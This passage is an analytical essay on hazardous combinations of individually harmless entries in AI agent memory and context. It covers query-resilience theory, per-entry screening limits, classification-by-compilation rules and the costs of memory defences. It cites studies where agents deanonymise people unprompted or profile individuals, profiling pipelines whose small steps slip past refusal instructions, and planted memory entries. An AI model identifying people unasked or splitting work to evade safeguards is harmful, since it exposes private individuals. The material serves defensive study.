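Buneman and colleagues prove one exception, for queries that use only projection and join, where the joined tables are all different and only neighbouring tables in the sequence share columns. For these queries, an algorithm can find the smallest deletion in polynomial time. It builds a network in which every route from start to finish is a witness, then finds the smallest set of rows whose deletion cuts every route.

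The resilience of a true query is the smallest number of rows whose deletion makes it false. In *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015) prove exactly when resilience is hard to compute for conjunctive queries in which no table appears twice. Before applying their theorem, one marks a table as undeletable if its variables include all those of another deletable table and at least one more. This doesn't change the resilience, because deleting rows from the other table always works at least as well.

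Deciding whether k deletions are enough is NP-complete if the resulting query contains a triad, and takes polynomial time otherwise. A triad is a set of three deletable tables in which every pair is connected by a chain of shared variables that uses none of the third table's variables. Suppose one table lists which person uses which room, another lists which key opens which room, and a third lists which person holds which key. A query for a person, a room and a key that match in all three tables contains a triad.

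A triad needs three tables whose entries can be deleted. If every sufficient set consists of one note about the code and one page with the matching fact, there are only two such tables and so no triad. The smallest breaking set is then easy to find, however many notes and pages there are.

A memory store is often closer to a single table, so a query that combines two entries uses the same table twice, which is called a self-join. *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (2019) proves that a triad makes resilience NP-complete for queries with self-joins too. These queries can be hard even without a triad. For example, if any two entries can form a sufficient pair, finding the smallest breaking set is the vertex-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

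Scoring entries can be harder than finding what to delete. Freire and colleagues prove that computing responsibility is at least as hard as computing resilience, and give a query for which resilience can be computed in polynomial time but responsibility is NP-complete. They also correct the classification by Meliou and colleagues, which had listed some queries as easy when computing responsibility for them is hard.

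Livshits and colleagues prove a similar result for exact Shapley values, covering conjunctive queries with a yes-or-no answer and no self-joins. A query is hierarchical if, for any two of its variables, the tables that use one include all the tables that use the other, or no table uses both. If the query is hierarchical, an algorithm can compute the Shapley value of any row in polynomial time. Otherwise the problem is FP^#P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

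The smallest query that fails this condition is R(x), S(x, y), T(y), where a row of S links a row of R to a row of T. Its exact Shapley values are hard to compute, but its resilience can be computed in polynomial time because the tables form a chain. Livshits and colleagues also show that random sampling can efficiently approximate the Shapley values to within any chosen percentage. But the five-entry case shows that even exact values can lead to the wrong deletion.

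### Where a language model differs from a database

A database engine can use the query to find witnesses without trial and error, but an investigator has to find a language model's sufficient sets by calling the model. The theorems that guarantee fast algorithms therefore apply only after the investigator has found the sets, and they do not limit how many calls that takes.

Another difference is that the model's output varies between runs. Suppose the model gives the code in 70% of runs whenever it has a sufficient set. If the context holds 50 entries and only three are necessary, a search with one run per test will wrongly restore about 14 of the other 47. Running each test five times, and treating the output as present if it appears at least once, reduces the chance of any such mistake to about 11%.

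That rule makes the opposite mistake more likely. If the model still produces the output in 2% of runs without a necessary entry, the output will appear at least once in five runs about 10% of the time. The search then discards the entry, and most later tests fail because the context is no longer sufficient. Running the final set several times will usually reveal the mistake. A proposed breaking set needs even more runs, since it takes about 300 without the output to be 95% confident that its rate is below 1%.

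The database results also assume that extra rows never remove an answer. Notice F breaks this assumption because it suppresses the output, so none of the deletion searches can start while F is in the context. It is safer to remove entries until no subset of the rest can produce the output. The hitting-set rule then holds even when entries suppress one another, because the remaining entries must not contain any sufficient set. Testing all the remaining entries together is no longer enough, so the investigator also has to test smaller contexts, starting with those that omit notices like F.

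Finally, the order of entries can change a language model's output, whereas the order of rows doesn't change a database's answer. In a demonstration by Rorseth and colleagues, a small Llama 2 model had to choose the best of three tennis players from several documents with different rankings. It chose Roger Federer when a ranking by match wins came first, and Novak Djokovic when that document moved to second place. Removing an entry moves every later entry up, so an output may disappear because of the new positions rather than the missing entry.

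An investigator can check for this by shuffling the remaining entries. Deleting A and C leaves three entries, which have only six possible orders, so the investigator can test them all. Eight entries have 40,320 orders, so a longer context calls for a random sample. If any order brings the output back, the remaining entries still contain a sufficient set, and the loop has to continue.

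## Choosing what to remove when every piece has harmless uses

The searches in the previous section minimize the number of deletions needed to stop an unwanted output. This is the right aim only if all entries are equally dispensable. In a working store, the entries behind the archive code also help the agent with ordinary tasks, so the maintainer must consider what harmless work each deletion would prevent.

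### The argument against screening entries one by one

The simplest safeguard is to read each entry when somebody saves it and reject the dangerous ones. The argument that such screening cannot remove hazardous combinations has four premises:

1. Each entry in the combination passes review when the reviewer reads it alone.
2. The hazard arises only when the entries are together.
3. The reviewer's verdict on an entry depends on that entry and nothing else.
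4. Each entry has harmless uses.

A rule that evaluates each entry on its own will admit the note (A) and the history page (B) together if it admits each separately. To keep the pair out, it must reject A or B from every store, including those where the other is missing and the entry can do no harm.

The reasoning is valid, but it shows only that screening rejects some harmless material, not that it rejects a lot. A rule need only reject enough entries to leave every sufficient set incomplete, so the loss may be small.

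Whether an entry passes review on its own depends on what the reviewer checks for. Entry A will pass if the reviewer checks whether it contains the code, but not if the reviewer checks whether it explains how to find a code. In MemPoison, the benchmark of planted entries described earlier, checking one entry at a time more than halved the corrupted answers even when the attack needed several entries, so some of those entries must have looked suspicious on their own.

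Part of the combination may also be enough to create the hazard. If the person asking already knows the founding year, A is dangerous alone, and a test that uses only the store's entries will not show this.

A reviewer can avoid the dilemma by checking the rest of the store before deciding, but most safeguards for agents don't do this. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes between secrets that someone can deduce from a single response and secrets that they can deduce only by combining several. It describes the second kind as the outcome that controls on individual steps address least.

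### Private facts from scattered cues

Privacy research provides the best evidence that real material can satisfy the first two premises. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents the film ratings of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users, plus a few ratings from one of them with some of the scores and dates altered, and asked them to identify that user. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a matching algorithm that specialists had designed by hand (60.2% with a looser tolerance for dates). Claude 4.5 succeeded only 53.3% of the time, so the advantage depends on the model.

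A second experiment tested whether agents identify people when nobody asks them to. Each case had two tables of ten people, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both. The experimenters kept only scenarios whose task required both tables. When the user asked a harmless question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 still named the shared person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%.

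Ko and colleagues also tested an agent with web access on real records with the names removed. It identified ten people from 40 search histories, counting only those the experimenters could confirm, and one person from 30 masked chatbot conversations. The researchers had picked these records for their revealing details, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searched the web for facts about a person, starting with only a name and an employer or university. They tested it on 30 consenting researchers. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, at a cost of less than $3 per person. Human experts found about 15 facts, all correct, in roughly the same time. In a second study with 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds, the agent found about 68 facts per person,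 and the volunteers confirmed 92% of what it reported.

These totals include facts found in full on a single page, so they don't measure joint effects. In one case, though, the agent combined a volunteer's posts to infer facts that no single post contained. The volunteer had posted from cafés near work in one city, from another city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. The agent worked out the weekly commute, where the family home was and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was.

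### Whether one piece carries the link

A natural reply is that one piece usually links the others, so a reviewer can block that piece and admit the rest. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, defends this view for government secrets. It cites a US Department of Energy rule that officials must not divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. If every part were public, anyone could put the classified information back together, so at least one key part must stay secret. The chapter calls this the keystone principle.

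In the archive case, any visitor can read the founding year on a plaque, but only the note, A, connects that year to the box. A reviewer can recognise A as the risky entry without knowing about B or C.

The chapter also argues that because releasing one unclassified item causes no damage, releasing any number causes none. This assumes that damage is additive, which is false in the archive case.

Some combinations have no keystone, meaning no single piece links the others. The chapter discusses a hypothetical rule under which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, and considers how to treat a list of 23 or 499. If knowing any 450 locations would do damage, officials would have to withhold 51 of the 500. In general, if any k of n pieces are enough, a breaking set needs n − k + 1 pieces. A 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin quoted in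 the chapter recommends a similar approach for production records, which is to classify enough of them that nobody can assemble a revealing total from the rest.

When Ko and colleagues reduced the number of known Netflix ratings from eight to two, GPT-5's success rate at identifying people fell only from 99% to 79%. Many different pairs of ratings were enough to identify someone, so hiding one distinctive rating would protect few people.

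US classification policy also allows officials to restrict the combination itself. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets them classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship". The association must meet the usual standards for classification, and the individual items must not reveal it. The second condition amounts to joint necessity. According to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, an earlier order used the same wording, and the US Navy told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations. Executive Order 13526 still set the rules in August 2026, as ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* confirms. (ISOO is the office that oversees classification.)

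The chapter objects to such rules mainly because an adversary who can obtain the unclassified items can compile them independently. But it treats a compilation differently when the compiler has added expert judgement, for example in selecting the items. A retriever that picks two relevant entries out of a million makes a similar selection. Facts can therefore be more dangerous in an agent's context than scattered through public records, even though anyone could in principle collect them.

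### What each deletion costs

Suppose 40 harmless tasks use A, 5 use B and 3 use the plaque report (C), and no task uses more than one of them.

| Deleted | Harmless tasks lost | Does the model give the code? | And after somebody saves another entry with the year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | yes, from A and C | yes |
| C | 3 | yes, from A and B | yes |
| B and C | 8 | no | yes |
| A | 40 | no | no |

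Deleting A would require the fewest deletions, but deleting B and C instead would lose only a fifth as many harmless uses. The hitting-set methods in the previous section can account for this if they weight each entry by its number of harmless uses and minimise the total weight deleted.

The cheaper deletion is also less durable. As long as A is in the store, any new entry that mentions the founding year makes the code available again. Deleting A costs 32 more tasks, so it is worthwhile if

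(chance that the year returns) × (harm if it does, measured in lost tasks) > 32

If a leaked code would be as bad as losing 1,000 tasks, deleting A is the better choice once the chance exceeds 3.2%. The maintainer could instead watch for new sources and delete each one. If each serves four harmless tasks on average, this loses fewer tasks than deleting A until the eighth new source, when the losses are equal. The maintainer should then delete A and restore the pages.

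A reviewer who rejects whichever entry would complete a sufficient set leaves this choice to the order in which entries are saved. If A comes first, the reviewer rejects B and C and loses 8 tasks. If B comes first, the reviewer rejects A and loses 40.

Pages can also have joint effects on harmless uses, and then the losses from deleting each page separately don't sum to the loss from deleting them all. Suppose either page B or page C is enough for three tasks, and two others need B. Deleting B alone loses two tasks and deleting C alone loses none, but deleting both loses five. A maintainer who tested one deletion at a time would expect to lose only two, so the loss has to be measured for the whole set.

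### Four remedies

Besides deleting an entry, the maintainer can break a combination by keeping certain entries out of the same context, rewriting an entry to drop the linking detail, or checking the output before anybody sees it. For the row on rewriting, suppose A also includes where the box stands and who looks after it, and that 38 of A's 40 tasks need only those details.

| Remedy | Harmless tasks lost | If another entry repeats the year | Main limit |
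|---|---|---|---|
| Delete B and C | 8 | the code is available again | the maintainer must find every source |
| Delete A | 40 | no change | high cost |
| Keep A apart from B and C | 0 | available again, unless the rule covers any source of the year | people can combine separate answers |
| Rewrite A without the link | 2 | no change | copies of the old note may survive |
| Check the output | 0 if the check makes no mistakes | no change | missed leaks and false alarms |

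**Keeping entries apart** has no downside here only because no harmless task needs A together with a page. The rule would block an authorised archivist who asked for the code. It also has to cover everything the agent carries from one step to the next, because an agent can read A, write a summary and then retrieve B. Even a strict rule can't stop somebody from asking how the staff chose the code, asking later when the town hall opened, and combining the answers.

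Designers of statistical databases have long dealt with this problem, which they call inference control. Such a database answers questions about groups while hiding individual records. Suppose a payroll database gives totals only for groups of five or more. Somebody asks for the total salary of all ten people in a department, then for the total without Ana. Both questions satisfy the rule, but subtracting the second answer from the first gives Ana's salary.

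One defence, query auditing, is to keep a history of the answers and refuse any question whose answer would reveal a secret when combined with earlier answers. Which questions are refused therefore depends on the order in which they are asked, and the defence fails if two people with separate accounts share their answers. Refusals can also give information away. If an agent gives the founding year of every building except the town hall, it reveals that the town hall's year matters.

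Another defence adds random noise to each answer, enough to hide one person without much changing the total for a large group. Someone could average the noise away by repeating a question, so the database must also limit the number of questions or add more noise as more are asked. Noise would not help with the archive, because a slightly wrong year would be useless for harmless tasks too.

**Rewriting an entry** is the best option in the table because it removes the only link and keeps most of A's uses. Similarly, under the US order, when classified information makes up a small part of a document, officials should move it to a classified addendum where practicable so that the rest can circulate. Chen and colleagues also suggest that people who publish personal information leave out full names and strip hidden data from photographs, though they did not measure how much this would help.

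The method works only if the combination has a linking detail and the maintainer can remove it cleanly. Ko and colleagues masked names, email addresses and file paths in the chatbot conversations, but the agent still identified one person from their workplace, research topic, location and career dates. The old wording may also survive in summaries, caches and history tables, as the earlier studies of deletion found.

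**Checking the output** leaves the store intact, but the check has to cover the question as well as the answer. "1874" is a harmless reply to somebody who asks when the town hall opened, and a filter that blocked the number would block that reply too. A filter that looked for the word "code" beside the number could miss a reply that gives only the number. Checking one reply at a time also can't stop a person from collecting the pieces in separate conversations.

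Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured how well agents detect this kind of collecting. In each of 119 scenarios, several agents held separate tables that were harmless on their own. One table might match customer numbers to names, another to purchases, and a third might list insurance claims. Together they could reveal that a named man with no diagnosis was monitoring his heart. A questioning agent received a correct plan for combining the tables and asked the others its questions one at a time. In other runs, the combined answer was harmless and the agents were supposed to help.

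The table shows the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed, followed by the percentage of harmless ones in which it succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent considers only its own table | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| It also knows the sensitive combination and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
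| It also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Agents share histories and vote, and one objection blocks the answer | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With the simplest defence, Qwen and Gemini apparently could not distinguish sensitive questions from harmless ones. Qwen's questioner failed in 31.1% of the sensitive scenarios and the same share of the harmless ones, so many of the apparent blocks may have been ordinary mistakes. Telling Qwen which combination was sensitive and what the questioner had already asked made no clear difference, but it helped GPT-5 considerably.

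Sharing histories and voting prevented most leaks, and success on harmless questions was no lower than with the simplest defence. But in the best result, agents answered the harmless question and blocked the sensitive one in only 61.8% of matched pairs. The agents in the stronger defences also knew in advance which combination was sensitive, so we can infer little from the results about combinations that nobody has listed.

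Instructing the model is an easier form of output control to apply, but the results are mixed. Ko and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) that warned against identifying people. On the harmless requests, it cut the rate of identification to between 0% and 7%, but the share of tasks completed also fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. When the user named a person to look for, Claude 4.5's task completion fell from 99% to 45%.

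Chen and colleagues tried a similar instruction against their profiling agent, and it almost never worked. The agent splits the job into small steps, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page, and the highest refusal rate at any step was 6.9%. The instruction failed because no step looks like profiling on its own, and screening individual entries fails for the same reason.

### What memory defences cost in ordinary use

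The archive figures are invented, and few studies have measured the downsides of real memory defences when nothing is wrong. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences on ordinary conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, with 255 questions per run and three runs per condition. One defence looked for suspicious phrases, one checked where text came from, and one used a model to judge whether each new turn was suspicious. The fourth, a reranker, used a model to judge whether to trust each retrieved memory, without giving the model the question or the conversation the memory came from.

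No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy. The reranker changed it by +0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8, so a loss of one or two points remains possible. The reranker increased token use by 3.0%, and all four defences together increased it by 4.5%. The two defences that made no model calls added no tokens and never blocked anything.

The reranker made many mistakes that don't show up in the accuracy figures. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A reviewer found good grounds for only two of 50 sampled drops. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, though only three of those 26 turned a right answer into a wrong one.

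A filter that wrongly removes memories is more likely to damage answers that need several of them. If it has an independent 2.2% chance of dropping each memory, an answer that needs three will lose at least one about 6.5% of the time. A filter that judges memories separately can therefore break up harmless combinations without being any better at finding hazardous ones.

Bhowmik's results also show that the loss of accuracy is easy to mismeasure. An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but 2.9 of those points came from using a different model to answer the questions. The check on where text came from never blocked anything, but accuracy on one conversation still differed by 9 points between the runs with and without it, because the system had extracted slightly different memories. A maintainer who compares a store before and after a deletion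 could easily mistake such variation for the effect of the deletion.

These figures are for defences against planted text, and Bhowmik did not test whether the defences stop attacks or detect dangerous combinations. Other defences have reduced usefulness far more. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that read untrusted text, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

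### When the pieces are in training documents

All four remedies assume that the pieces appear together in a context. A model can also combine them during training, when they become part of its weights. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence of this. In one of its five tasks, the researchers trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city labeled only by a code. The model could then identify the city without writing out any reasoning, although no training document named it. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

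*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts stated in earlier training data to draw inferences about examples of behaviour. It also cites work showing that models can describe a behaviour they have learned only from examples, and that they absorb more from sources whose claims fit the rest of the training data.

Keeping documents apart is much harder in training than in retrieval. Every training document changes the same weights, so the model can combine pieces that never appear side by side. Deleting the documents afterwards does not change the weights. Removing the link from one document may achieve little if the model can infer it from a pattern across hundreds of others. Of the four remedies, only the output check still applies unchanged after training.

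Testing is harder too, because measuring v for a subset of the documents takes a new training run instead of a few model calls. Showing the model all the documents in one context would take less compute but is not a safe substitute. Treutlein and colleagues found that training sometimes let a model infer the hidden fact when placing the same examples in its context did not.
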